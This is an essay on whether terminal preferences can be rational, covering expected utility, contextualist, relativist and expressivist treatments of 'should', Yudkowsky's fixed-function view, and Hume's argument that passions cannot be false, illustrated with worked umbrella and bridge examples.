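# Can Terminal Preferences Be Rational or Irrational? Factual Truth and Truth Relative to a Utility Function

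## Terminal preferences, utility functions and the meanings of "rational"

A terminal preference is a desire for something for its own sake. People usually want a friend to recover from an illness in this way, whereas they usually want money for what it will buy. Philosophers also speak of final ends or ultimate desires, and they have long disagreed, among themselves and with economists, about whether terminal preferences can be rational or irrational.

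Two people, Ines and Tom, are about to set out on the same long walk. Both put the chance of rain at 60 percent. Both rank staying dry with their hands free first, staying dry but carrying an umbrella second, and getting wet last. Ines takes an umbrella and Tom leaves his at home. Neither knows anything that the other doesn't. Both dislike getting wet for its own sake, rather than for consequences such as a cold, but they dislike it to different degrees.

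Hardly anyone would call Ines or Tom irrational, but there are two different reasons for not doing so. Perhaps reason limits what a person may want for its own sake, and both of them are well within those limits. Or perhaps it sets no limits here, because such wants can't be rational or irrational, just as a number can't have a colour. The difference hardly matters for umbrellas, but it matters a good deal for a person who knows all the facts, reasons without error, and wants to suffer. That person could be irrational on the first view but not on the second.

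### Means and ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, tried to make the distinction between means and ends exact in his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. English blurs the distinction by using the verb "want" for both. A man may want to save his sister's life and want to give her penicillin, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. So his preference for giving her penicillin is instrumental, and his preference that she live is terminal.

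Put like that, the distinction has a hole in it. Suppose that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The brother would weep and withhold the penicillin. His wish that she live then seems to depend on consequences after all. Yudkowsky's way out is to leave English behind and describe a very simple decision-maker with four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, the sister dies;
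- a list of actions: give penicillin, don't give it;
- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3.

The decision-maker works out the expected utility of each action, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action that scores highest. For an action $A$,

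$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid A)\,U(o)$$

where the sum runs over the outcomes $o$, $P(o \mid A)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. Giving penicillin comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it comes to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

The black hole is not a problem in this scheme, because an outcome is a complete course of events. "She recovers and the Earth survives" and "she recovers and the Earth vanishes" are separate outcomes with separate utilities. Terminal preferences are part of the utility function, and an outcome's utility can't depend on later consequences because the outcome already includes them.

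Instrumental preferences are not among the four parts. They appear only when one spells out the chain of causes between act and outcome, where they save the planner work. If getting into the car nearly always helps with getting to the shop, a planner can aim at getting into the car without working out the rest each time. But the intermediate step is valuable only for what it leads to, which is why nobody who wants to drive to the shop gets into the car by ripping off its door with a steam shovel. Its value also depends on beliefs. If the brother starts to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, penicillin loses its appeal, though his utility function is unchanged. One clear way to criticise what someone wants is therefore to show that the want is instrumental and that the belief behind it is false or groundless. It is unclear whether any comparable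 criticism can apply to a terminal preference.

Yudkowsky also uses the scheme to diagnose a confusion in one defense of the claim that people care only about their own states of mind. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher defending the claim answers that she must have valued that choice above the others, because of the feeling of importance she attached to it. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, the programming term for using a value of one type where another belongs. Utility applies to outcomes, and expected utility applies to acts. The philosopher began with a claim about outcomes, that the mother ranks possible futures only by how she feels in them, and ended with a claim about an act, that pushing her son ranked highest. In this scheme a decision-maker always chooses the act it ranks highest, so the answer would be true of the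 mother no matter what she ultimately cared about. Calling someone "irrational" can lead to the same confusion. A man who refuses penicillin for his dying sister may have strange probabilities or strange utilities, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone.

Real wants are harder to sort into means and ends than invented ones. In an argument over banning guns, each side may suspect the other of monstrous values when they disagree only about whether a ban would lower crime. Lower crime is not a terminal preference either, since people want it for the sake of lives and happiness. A defender of gun rights may value freedom as an end in itself or as another means. Yudkowsky thinks people do not know their own terminal values and can discover them only through error-prone investigation. If so, some people who are called irrational for their deepest wants are being criticized for a means they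 have mistaken for an end.

### What the numbers in a utility function mean

Ines and Tom rank their three outcomes in the same order, so the order cannot explain why they act differently. Their utilities can. The case adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which assigns utilities to the outcomes.

| | Wet | Dry, with umbrella | Dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
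|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Tom | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

For Ines, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the certain 5 she gets from taking it. For Tom, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than his certain 4. At a 70 percent chance of rain both would take an umbrella, and at 40 percent neither would. They choose differently only when the chance of rain is between one half and two thirds.

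Most decision theorists now treat these numbers as a record of Ines's and Tom's preferences, not as amounts of something, such as pleasure, that the two are trying to collect. The classic utilitarians, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, did use "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on the methods of economics, illustrates the modern usage with Jill, who lists her options on lined paper. She puts the options she prefers on higher lines and those between which she is indifferent on the same line. She then numbers the lines however she likes, so long as higher lines get higher numbers, and those numbers are her utilities. She can do this if her preferences are complete, so that every option has a place, and transitive, so that no option has more than one. The banana has more utility than the apple because she prefers it, so its greater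 utility can't explain why she took it.

Jill's list gives the order of her options but not the distances between them, and Ines and Tom differ in those distances. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring them with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on the scale, we find the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller likes exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.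 Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding the same number to each does not change any choice.

By this test, staying dry with an umbrella is halfway from the worst outcome to the best for Ines, but only a third of the way for Tom. No change of scale turns her function into his, so they have different preferences. But we can't infer from her 10 and his 8 that she enjoys a dry walk more, because each scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Neither of them wants utility in addition to wanting to be dry. Arbital's online reference page *Utility function* gives the example of chocolate ice cream, which an agent does not pursue in order to obtain a separate good called utility.

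Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function of this kind exists for anyone whose preferences, including preferences between lotteries, satisfy a short list of axioms. Theorists still argue about whether rationality demands each axiom, but none of the axioms requires a person to want any particular thing, so someone who longed for pain could satisfy them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory therefore calls the theory a "minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

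The standard theory of rational choice rules out no terminal preference, but this does not show that every terminal preference is acceptable. A sentence can likewise follow every rule of grammar and still be false. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* sets out the axioms and holds that preferences are open to rational criticism and that a purely formal theory may be too weak. The mathematics also does not require utilities to represent what anyone wants. The philosopher John Broome reads them as measures of how good outcomes objectively are, and the formula for expected utility works equally well on his reading.

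### Four senses of "rational"

Yudkowsky observes in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* that when people call something rational, they are often just saying more stridently that it is true or good. He reserves the word for two things. He defines epistemic rationality as systematically making one's beliefs more accurate. Philosophers more often define it in terms of evidence, so that a belief is epistemically rational if the evidence supports it, even if it later proves false. Instrumental rationality concerns action, and consists in achieving one's values, whatever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines it similarly, saying that a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she takes suitable means to her ends. Some philosophers think that practical reason consists of nothing else, a view called instrumentalism.

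A man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate is irrational in a sense that neither definition quite captures. His beliefs do not fit together, which one can see without having a view about taxes or knowing his evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) calls this kind of incoherence structural irrationality. It usually lies in a combination of attitudes rather than in any single one. Preferences can also be incoherent, and the standard example is a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is also incoherent to intend an end without intending what one believes to be the necessary means, so coherence and instrumental rationality overlap. They are not the same, however, since an investor who trusts astrology and trades strictly by the stars may lose everything while being perfectly coherent.

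Substantive rationality means responding to the reasons one has. Someone can stake his life savings on a horse race without contradicting himself. If he is irrational, it is because there are strong reasons not to do it. Reasons and rationality can diverge when people are ignorant. Parfit (2001) gives the example of a man who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, even though he has no reason to jump and only thinks he does. In Parfit's view, reasons come from the facts, while the rationality of desires and acts depends on beliefs, so reasons and rationality agree once a person knows the relevant facts.

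Some philosophers, including Broome, deny that this last sense is a sense of "rational" at all. They argue that a person's rationality depends only on what is in her mind, whereas her reasons depend on the world. If a woman's fish carries salmonella, she has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational to eat it if she has no idea that it is contaminated. Defenders of substantive rationality answer that it requires people to respond only to the reasons that their evidence makes available, and her evidence does not include the salmonella. It is hard to say how much of this dispute is about the word "rational". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality notes that those who keep the word for coherence still accept that there are things a person has most reason to do or think.

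### What "terminal preferences cannot be irrational" might mean

"Not irrational" is also ambiguous. It can mean arational, as digestion is, because digestion isn't the kind of thing that can be rational or irrational. It can also mean rationally permitted, as a trip to the supermarket is when a person has adequate reason to go and adequate reason not to. Only the trip has met a standard of rationality, one that something else could fail. So anyone who thinks terminal preferences are arational can't call any of them rational or irrational. On that view, wanting one's children to flourish is no more rational than wanting them to suffer.

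*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives two examples that can be used to test this. Yolanda prefers blueberries to strawberries, and according to the chapter, this preference taken by itself is not open to rational appraisal. Peter prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to a portion of carrots, which breaks no rule of the economist's model unless he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. Someone who regards all such preferences as arational has to treat Peter's the same way as Yolanda's, but someone who thinks that reason permits Yolanda's preference can still say that it forbids Peter's.

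The claim that terminal preferences cannot be irrational is more open to dispute in some senses of "rational" than in others. In the epistemic sense, it is close to trivial, because evidence supports beliefs and a preference is not a belief, unless wanting something for its own sake involves believing that it is good.

In the instrumental sense of "rational", the claim is true almost by definition, because a preference is terminal only to the extent that it is not a preference for a means. The one complication is that having a preference can itself help or hinder people in getting what they want. A golfer who cares about winning for its own sake may grow so tense that she would win more often if she cared less. That gives her a reason to care less about winning, but it does not show that winning is the wrong thing to want.

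If "irrational" means incoherent, the claim that terminal preferences cannot be irrational is false for sets of preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is irrational, even if all three preferences are terminal. But the irrationality can't be attributed to any one of the three, because reversing any of them would remove the cycle. The philosopher Donald Hubin calls a desire intrinsically irrational only if its irrationality doesn't depend on anything else about the person, including their other beliefs and desires. A preference that is irrational only as part of a cycle fails that test. So someone who defends the claim can accept that cyclic preferences are irrational and hold the narrower position that no terminal preference is irrational on its own.

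In the substantive sense, the claim is a serious thesis and the subject of most of the disagreement. It is true if all reasons for wanting things ultimately come from other wants, and false if, for instance, what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whatever else they want. David Hume gave the most famous argument for it, that a passion cannot be false and so cannot be contrary to reason. Realists about reasons, who hold that some truths about what a person has reason to want do not depend on what anyone wants, reject the claim. But a realist who, like Broome, reserves the word "rational" for coherence can agree that the man who wants agony for its own sake is not irrational, but hold that he has every reason to want something else.

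## Claims true of the world and claims true relative to a utility function

"There is a 60 percent chance of rain" is true or false regardless of what Ines and Tom want. "It is better to take an umbrella" is true relative to Ines's utilities and false relative to Tom's, even though they agree about the weather. Much of the case that terminal preferences can't be rationally criticized depends on this difference.

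Philosophers of language use "world" for a complete way things might be, including the past, the future and what everybody thinks and wants. A factual claim is true or false at a world $w$ alone. An evaluative claim, if it really is different, is true or false only relative to both a world $w$ and a utility function $u$. When acts have uncertain results, its truth also depends on a probability function $p$. "Act A is better than act B" is then true at $\langle w, p, u\rangle$ exactly when A has the higher expected utility, calculated with $p$ and $u$. The world determines which acts are open to the agent and what they can lead to.

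### One bridge, two verdicts

A town has an old bridge with a 10 percent chance of collapse. Replacing it would cost 20 units and remove the danger. Two town council members, Ana and Ben, accept these figures, but Ana counts a collapse as a loss of 500 units and Ben counts it as a loss of 100.

For Ben, keeping the old bridge has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so paying 20 to replace it is worse. For Ana, the expected loss is 0.1 × 500 = 50, so replacing it is better. Replacing the bridge is the better choice whenever a collapse counts as more than 200. Only the proportions matter, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. A collapse is 25 times as bad as the bill for Ana and five times as bad for Ben.

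The facts still matter to both of them. Ana would keep the bridge only if the chance of collapse were below 4 percent, and Ben would replace it only if the chance were above 20 percent. A new survey that put the chance at 3 percent, or at 30, would end the dispute without changing what either of them wants. If the chance is between 4 and 20 percent, no survey of the bridge can end the dispute.

Probabilities can raise a similar difficulty. The 10 percent figure is a fact about the world if it is the rate at which bridges of this type fail, but if it is a credence, we need to know whose. MacFarlane (2011), in *Relativism*, gives the example of Maria, who says that Joe might be in Boston. George knows that Joe is down the hall and rejects what she said, though she was right that her own information left this possibility open. Ana and Ben share their probabilities, so they differ only in their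 utilities.

### What becomes factual once the function has a name

Old pulp magazines often had covers on which a bug-eyed monster carried off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky (2008), in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, imagines an artist, Fred, who defends such a cover by saying that even a monster can see how attractive the woman is. Fred mistakenly treats attractiveness as depending only on the woman, when it also depends on the admirer.

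The essay corrects the mistake with currying, a programming technique that fixes one input of a function to produce a simpler function. If we give "plus" only the number 2, we get a function that adds 2 to anything. If we give "attractiveness" only Fred, we get a fixed function that scores people by their curves, skin and clothing. Its definition doesn't mention Fred. The woman scores 5 on this function and 0.01 on the monster's, on which a slime mould scores 3. Fred and the monster can agree on all these scores. It is a separate fact about Fred that he chooses partners by the first function.

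The bridge example works the same way. Let $u_{500}$ be Ana's utility function and $u_{100}$ be Ben's. "Replacing the bridge maximises expected $u_{500}$" is an ordinary factual claim, and Ben can check the calculation and accept it. "Ana has utility function $u_{500}$" is also a factual claim, about her psychology, and she could be wrong about it.

Claims about people's preferences are factual, because preferences are part of the world. "I would rather not listen to this singer" is as factual as a claim about the singer's age. A hearer can usually learn something true about the speaker's tastes even from "this singer is terrible". Only the bare claim, "we should replace the bridge", is incomplete until a utility function is specified. Ana and Ben can agree about what maximises each function and about who has which, but they will still vote differently because they have not settled which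 function to use.

Evaluating claims at pairs of worlds and utility functions does not answer that question. As MacFarlane points out, a theorist may add a standard of taste to a semantic theory simply to handle phrases such as "on any standard of taste", and assertions can still be absolutely accurate or inaccurate on that theory. A realist could likewise evaluate "should" at these pairs and hold that only one $u$ is correct. In a handbook survey, Suikkanen defines subjectivist and relativist views by two claims: that no moral standard is objectively correct, and that the truth of a moral claim depends on standards that some person or community accepts. The formalism allows for the second claim but does not support the first.

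Suppose Ana says "We should replace the bridge" and Ben says "No, we shouldn't." They have the same information and have both done the sums correctly. Four accounts of the bare "should" differ on whether Ana and Ben contradict each other and whether either can be mistaken.

### The speaker's own function

Contextualists hold that a bare "should" gets its missing standard from the situation where it is used, much as "here" refers to the place where it is said. In the simplest version, the standard is the speaker's own utility function. Ana means that replacing the bridge does best by $u_{500}$, and Ben means that it does not do best by $u_{100}$. Both are right, so they do not contradict each other. Either could have been mistaken by misreading the engineer's report, multiplying wrongly, or misjudging how much a collapse matters to them. But Ana can't be mistaken in giving a collapse a weight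 of 500, because her claim is about what follows from that weight.

Contextualism has trouble explaining Ben's "No". If Ana had said "Replacing it does best by my utilities", he would have had no reason to deny it. Contextualists have several replies to this problem of lost disagreement. One is that the relevant utility function need not be the speaker's. If both councillors are talking about what the town wants, they do contradict each other, and one of them is wrong about the town. This is often the right way to understand a council meeting, but the reply doesn't help when the councillors share no standard.

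Another reply is that people can be in conflict without contradicting each other. The town can't both keep the bridge and replace it, so Ana and Ben have something to fight about even if everything they say is true. A more refined version treats the exchange as a negotiation over the standard itself. Two coaches who know a player's exact height may still argue about whether he is "tall", because they disagree about what height should count as tall for the team. This seems to describe much evaluative argument fairly well. It is also a large concession, since Ana and Ben then disagree about which utility function to use, which is the one thing the contextualist's account of their words doesn't cover.

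### The assessor's function

MacFarlane's relativism keeps the contradiction by letting the truth of a claim vary with the person who assesses it. He states the rules for words such as "tasty". With utility functions in place of tastes, the contextualist and relativist rules for a claim made in context $c$ and assessed from context $c'$ are:

- contextualist: the claim is true if and only if it is true at $\langle w_c, u_c\rangle$, the world and the utility function of the speaker;
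- relativist: the claim is true if and only if it is true at $\langle w_c, u_{c'}\rangle$, the world of the speaker and the utility function of the assessor.

Under the relativist rule, Ana asserts exactly what Ben denies, and nobody can consistently accept both her assertion and his denial. Her claim is true as she assesses it and false as Ben assesses it, so each is mistaken by the other's assessment. There is no neutral position from which to say that one of them is really right.

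It is not obvious what truth "as assessed from" a context means, and MacFarlane admits that a rule for making assertions can't explain it. Speaker and assessor are the same person at the moment of speaking, so contextualism and relativism permit exactly the same assertions. They differ over when someone must take back an earlier assertion. MacFarlane's example is someone who said "fish sticks are tasty" at the age of ten and now finds them disgusting. The contextualist rule lets the old assertion stand because it was true by the child's tastes at the time, while the relativist rule requires the adult to take it back, even though the child did nothing wrong in making it.

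Suppose Ben comes to care about a collapse as much as Ana does, and someone reminds him of his vote. He might say "I was wrong" or "I was right, given what I cared about then." The first answer would be evidence against contextualism, but it would hardly favour relativism over realism, since realists also expect people to take back what they now think is false.

Wright (2021), in *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*, builds on an argument by Daan Evers to raise a deeper difficulty. If "replacing the bridge is better" is only relatively true, it is hard to say what state of affairs it represents. A full description of the town, the bridge and the risks leaves the claim true for Ana and false for Ben, so the claim can't represent anything in that description. It also can't represent the fact that replacing is better by Ana's function, because that is a different claim, which is not relative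 and which Ben accepts.

A relativist might answer that representation often depends on a point of view. For example, an outline of a hand with the thumb on the right depicts a left hand seen from the back or a right hand seen from the palm. Wright replies that the point of view here helps determine what the drawing represents. The relativist needs a single content that the same facts make true for one person and false for another.

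He concludes that claims with relative truth do not represent anything. But that alone gives someone who became a relativist out of suspicion of evaluative facts all that he wanted, so making truth relative adds nothing. The relativist could instead suppose that there are many worlds of value, one for each standard, and that Ana and Ben each describe their own correctly. Their claims would then be true in the ordinary sense, but Ana and Ben would again not disagree, just as someone who reports rain in Edinburgh does not disagree with someone who reports sunshine in Timbuktu.

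Wright asks instead what such claims are for. A man on a roller coaster shouts that the ride is terrific fun, notices his companions' grey faces, and then says only that he is enjoying it. The stronger claim is useful because it presents a reaction as a dependable one that others might share. Wright confines the proposal to basic matters of taste and leaves open whether it extends to morality. It does fit the council, where Ana invites the others to adopt her weighting when she says "we should replace the bridge" but not when she says "I would prefer to replace it." On this account, Ana may call Ben's claim false, but she is only expressing her rejection of it.

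### Worlds paired with plans

Expressivists explain what an evaluative sentence means by the attitude that people express with it, and they deny that this attitude is an ordinary belief about the world. Allan Gibbard formalized this idea, and *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist* (Silk 2015) explains and revises his account. In Gibbard's version, the content of a judgment is a set of pairs, each made up of a possible world and a "hyperplan", and to make a judgment is to rule out some of the pairs. A hyperplan is a plan so complete that it either permits or rejects each available act on every conceivable occasion for choice. Gibbard's earlier work used systems of norms instead of hyperplans.

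A utility function and probabilities yield a plan of this kind if one permits only the acts with the highest expected utility. Here is a small version for the bridge, with two possible risks and two ways of weighing a collapse. Each figure is the expected loss from keeping the bridge, to be compared with the cost of 20.

| | A collapse counts as 500 | A collapse counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance | 50: replace | 10: keep |
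| 3 percent chance | 15: keep | 3: keep |

"We should replace the bridge" rules out every pair except the one at the top left, so anyone who accepts it commits to a view about both the risk and the weighting. "If the chance is 10 percent, we should replace it" rules out only the pair at the top right. Someone who accepts that sentence and then learns that the chance is 10 percent must conclude that we should replace the bridge. The pairs can therefore represent reasoning that mixes facts with evaluations, which earlier expressivists found hard to explain.

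The sets of pairs show that "we should" and "it's not the case that we should" exclude each other, but an expressivist has to explain this by the attitudes themselves. Silk illustrates the problem with the sentence "Alice has to help the poor", which expresses an attitude of requiring her to help. "Alice doesn't have to help the poor" seems to express permitting her not to help. Requiring her not to help would be much too strong, and merely lacking the first attitude isn't enough, because a person who has never thought about Alice lacks it without thinking that she is free to refuse. But the expressivist then has to explain why permitting and requiring clash.

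Silk responds by replacing the plan with an ordering of worlds, read as a person's preferences. "Alice has to help" is true at a world and an ordering if and only if she helps in all of the top-ranked worlds. "She doesn't have to" is true if and only if she doesn't help in some of them. Accepting both sentences would require preferences that nobody can have, because Alice would have to help in all of the most preferred worlds and not help in some of them. This reduces the logic of "should" to the coherence of preferences, and Silk leaves it to decision theory to explain what is wrong with incoherent ones. The account also requires that preferring something is not just a way of believing it good. David Lewis proved a much-debated theorem on that question.

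On this account, Ana and Ben contradict each other because no coherent set of preferences fits both of their claims. Either of them could be mistaken about the bridge or have incoherent preferences. But if both are informed and have coherent preferences, neither has missed a fact. When Ana says that Ben is wrong, she is disagreeing with his preferences and expressing her own.

### One fixed function

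Yudkowsky's later essays treat "should" as the name of one particular function. *Mixed Reference* (2012) describes a table with a pile of two apples and a pile of three, and considers the statement that the product of the two numbers is six. The statement is true because a mathematical operation, applied to the physical apples, gives six. Nobody could find the six by grinding up the table, but the statement isn't pure mathematics either, since removing one apple would make it false.

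*By Which It May Be Judged* (Yudkowsky, 2012) applies this to fairness. Three people find an unowned pie at the same time. Yancy thinks a third each is fair, Zaire wants the whole pie, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. In a case this simple, he argues, fairness is equal division, which gives each person a third. Zaire may object that this definition favours the others, but Yudkowsky holds that people need to define what they are talking about before they can discuss it. Xannon's proposal fails to do this, because if "fair" meant whatever everyone thinks is fair, there would be nothing for those thoughts to be about.

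Some philosophers have compared this to rigid designation, in which a name picks out the same thing in every possible world. Yudkowsky declines the label because he cares about the function, not the word. Someone who uses the word "fair" for a different function hasn't said anything false.

Suppose a pill would change Ana's function from $u_{500}$ to $u_{100}$. If "should" meant "does best by whatever function I have at the time", the town could make it right to keep the bridge by giving her the pill. On the fixed-function account, the pill would change how she votes but not how she should vote. Yudkowsky similarly argues that no rearrangement of the physical world, not even rewriting a stone tablet of moral law, could make it good to kill babies. He infers that rightness is logical rather than physical. But a careful contextualist can say much the same about the pill by letting "should"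 refer to the function that the speaker actually has.

Whether Ana and Ben contradict each other depends on what they mean by their words. Yudkowsky distinguishes three sources of a dispute about fairness. People may use the same function but compute it incorrectly. They may apply it to false information, such as a mistaken belief that there are two pies. Or they may use the word for different functions, in which case they want different things but don't disagree about a common subject.

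The first possibility leaves more room for error than the simplest contextualism does. Nobody can directly inspect the function in their own head, so Ben might give a collapse a weight of 100 and be wrong by the function he has been using imperfectly. The third possibility leaves no room for error. Yudkowsky's example is Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Life is better than paperclips, because "better" names a function that ranks life higher, and it is equally true that Clippy's goal is arbitrary and unjustified. But Clippy is not mistaken, because it computes only what leads to more paperclips, not what is better. It would have no reason to dispute a claim about the human function.

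How much this helps with Ana and Ben depends on how much of a utility function humans share. A reader of the essay worried that people's moral intuitions might differ too widely for there to be a "we" at all. If Ana and Ben have fundamentally different utility functions, their disagreement is like the one each of them has with Clippy, and the account implies, as contextualism does, that they are talking past each other.

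Wei Dai's reply, *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), questions whether even one person has such a function. Someone who has verified a proof in a consistent system of mathematics won't find a valid proof of the opposite, but in ethics people constantly overturn one argument with another. For all we know, a person's conclusions depend on her mood or on the order in which she hears the arguments. Suppose Ana hears first about the families who cross the bridge and then about the clinic that the money could build, and arrives at 500. If she had heard about the clinic first, she might have arrived at 100. It is then unclear which function her "should" refers to.

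In the comments, Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed to have written the function down. His own moral arguments appeal to implicit and, he hopes, shared reasons, and he holds only that these reasons, and any idealised version of them, have some exact description. Another participant compared moral thinkers to the Pythagoreans, who quarrelled over whether irrational numbers existed and yet did not make arithmetic impossible. The same participant split Yudkowsky's view into three theses:

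- exact versions of concepts such as fairness are reasonable candidates for what moral words mean;
- these exact versions involve nothing more mysterious than physics and mathematics;
- it is useful to go on using moral words in this way.

Dai said he had no present objection to the second and third if he granted the first. But he pointed out that people use different reasoning to choose an exact version of a concept than they apply to it afterwards. That seems correct, and it matters here because choosing between 100 and 500 is choosing an exact version of a concept.

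*Human Values ≠ Goodness*, an essay from November 2025, gives a different argument against the first thesis. It argues that "goodness" and "human values" do not match, though people are tempted to define the first as the second. On its account, nobody gets to choose the definition of a common word, so the meaning of "goodness" has to be worked out from how people use the word, where the concept comes from and what mental pictures it brings up.

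### Which function to use

Someone who knows Ana's utility function and can calculate what it implies may still seem to have left out what she is wondering about. Bob's use of the word "water" is similar. Perhaps a substance is water, in Bob's language, if and only if he would call it water after as much time and study as he wanted. That still can't be what he means by the word, because to apply the definition he would have to ask what he would decide, and to decide that he would have to ask again, without end. He is thinking about the stuff in the glass, not about his own judgments. Ana is likewise thinking about the bridge and the people on it, not about which function describes her or what she would conclude if she were wiser.

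This counts most directly against the simple contextualist. A defender of the fixed function can reply that its definition mentions bridges and lives, not Ana. But the definition would have to be enormously long because it covers everything Ana thinks important. If Ben's version differs, we could say that he and Ana define a word differently, but that would be a strange way to describe a disagreement about what is important.

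Realists think that the disagreement has a right answer. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Debate*, opened a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum by defining moral realism as the view that some moral truths are stance independent, meaning they do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. This definition does not quite isolate what is in dispute. The results of applying $u_{500}$ and $u_{100}$ to the bridge do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them either. If "right" names a fixed function, claims about what is right are also stance independent. More ambitious realists hold that one function is correct for everybody, including Clippy.

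The argument for wanting this is that every evaluative question becomes trivial once the standard is named. Someone who knows exactly what liberalism and Nazism imply can still ask which is better justified, and saying that each does best by its own standard doesn't answer the question. The usual reply is to ask "Justified by what?" A further standard, such as consistency or fit with our considered judgments, would give the question an answer, but the realist will ask whether that standard is the right one. Finlay (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, describes metaethics as going in this kind of circle, repeating the same moves for "ought", "value", "reasons", "justification" and "authority", and blames a four-way ambiguity in all such words.

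Using utility functions to evaluate one another doesn't remove the circularity. Suppose that whoever persuades the other decides the vote. If the council uses Ben's function, $u_{100}$, it keeps the bridge, and the expected loss by Ana's function, $u_{500}$, is 50 instead of 20. If the council uses $u_{500}$, it replaces the bridge, and the loss by Ben's function is 20 instead of an expected 10. By each function, the council does better to use that function than the other.

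Realists also ask why the demand for a standard should stop at values. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and not observed until later. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Someone who projects "grue" expects emeralds first observed from 2030 on to be blue, and nearly everyone thinks this unreasonable, though the same observations support both predictions. Even if belief aims at the truth and preference has no such built-in aim, that doesn't tell us which prediction is reasonable, because both predictors aim at the truth. Anyone who thinks that $u$ is always up for choice must either say the same about $p$ or explain the difference.

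If "better" is relative to a utility function, then two utility functions have no ranking until someone supplies a standard. Opponents of realism often conclude instead that no utility function is better than any other, which treats unranked functions as tied. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, follows Ronald Dworkin in arguing that relativism is a position within ethics, on a level with utilitarianism, and not a view from outside it. In the bridge example, "$u_{100}$ is just as good a function to use as $u_{500}$" is itself an evaluative claim, so it too needs a utility function. It is false relative to Ana's, because using $u_{100}$ would leave her 30 worse off, and false relative to Ben's, because using $u_{500}$ would leave him 10 worse off.

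## The argument that a terminal preference cannot be irrational because it cannot be false

Ana gives the collapse of the bridge a weight of 500 and Ben gives it a weight of 100, and no survey could show either weight to be false. David Hume thought that such preferences can't be contrary to reason because they can't be false. He published this argument in 1739, in the second book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, and many later defenses of the claim that terminal preferences can't be irrational are versions of it.

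### Hume's argument

Hume was attacking the old view that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that reason ought to win. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* traces this view to Plato's *Republic* and the Stoics. Hume used "passion" for strong emotions such as anger and grief, but also for desires, aversions and quiet, lasting wants such as the love of life and kindness to children. Terminal preferences therefore count as passions.

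Hume gives two arguments in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. The first is about what moves people to act. Reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and nobody cares whether one thing causes another if they are indifferent to both. So reasoning directs existing impulses but doesn't create them. Hume infers that it can't hold a passion back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that, and he concludes that reason is the slave of the passions. But this doesn't show that a passion can't be contrary to reason, just as a referee's inability to stop a foul doesn't show that it wasn't a foul.

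The other argument is about truth, and it has three premises:

1. Reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood, so a thing can be contrary to reason only by being false.
2. Only what represents something else, as a copy represents its original, can be true or false.
3. A passion represents nothing.
4. So a passion can't be true or false (from 2 and 3).
5. So a passion can't be contrary to reason (from 1 and 4).

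The first premise uses Hume's own definition of reason. Piper's *Hume on Rational Final Ends* (1988) cites a passage in the third book of the *Treatise* that gives this definition, and Hume repeated it in 1757 in *A Dissertation on the Passions*. To support the third premise, Hume says that his anger refers to no other object, any more than his thirst does or his being more than five feet tall. A person's height cannot be false, although a statement about it can be.

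Hume allows people to call a passion unreasonable in two senses. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, like the terror of Parfit's hotel guest, who wrongly thinks the building is on fire. Or the person may choose means that won't achieve the end, as the guest would if he jumped into an empty canal. Both cases involve a false judgment, and Hume adds that, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable. He expects the passion to give way when the person discovers the error. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it's delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't.

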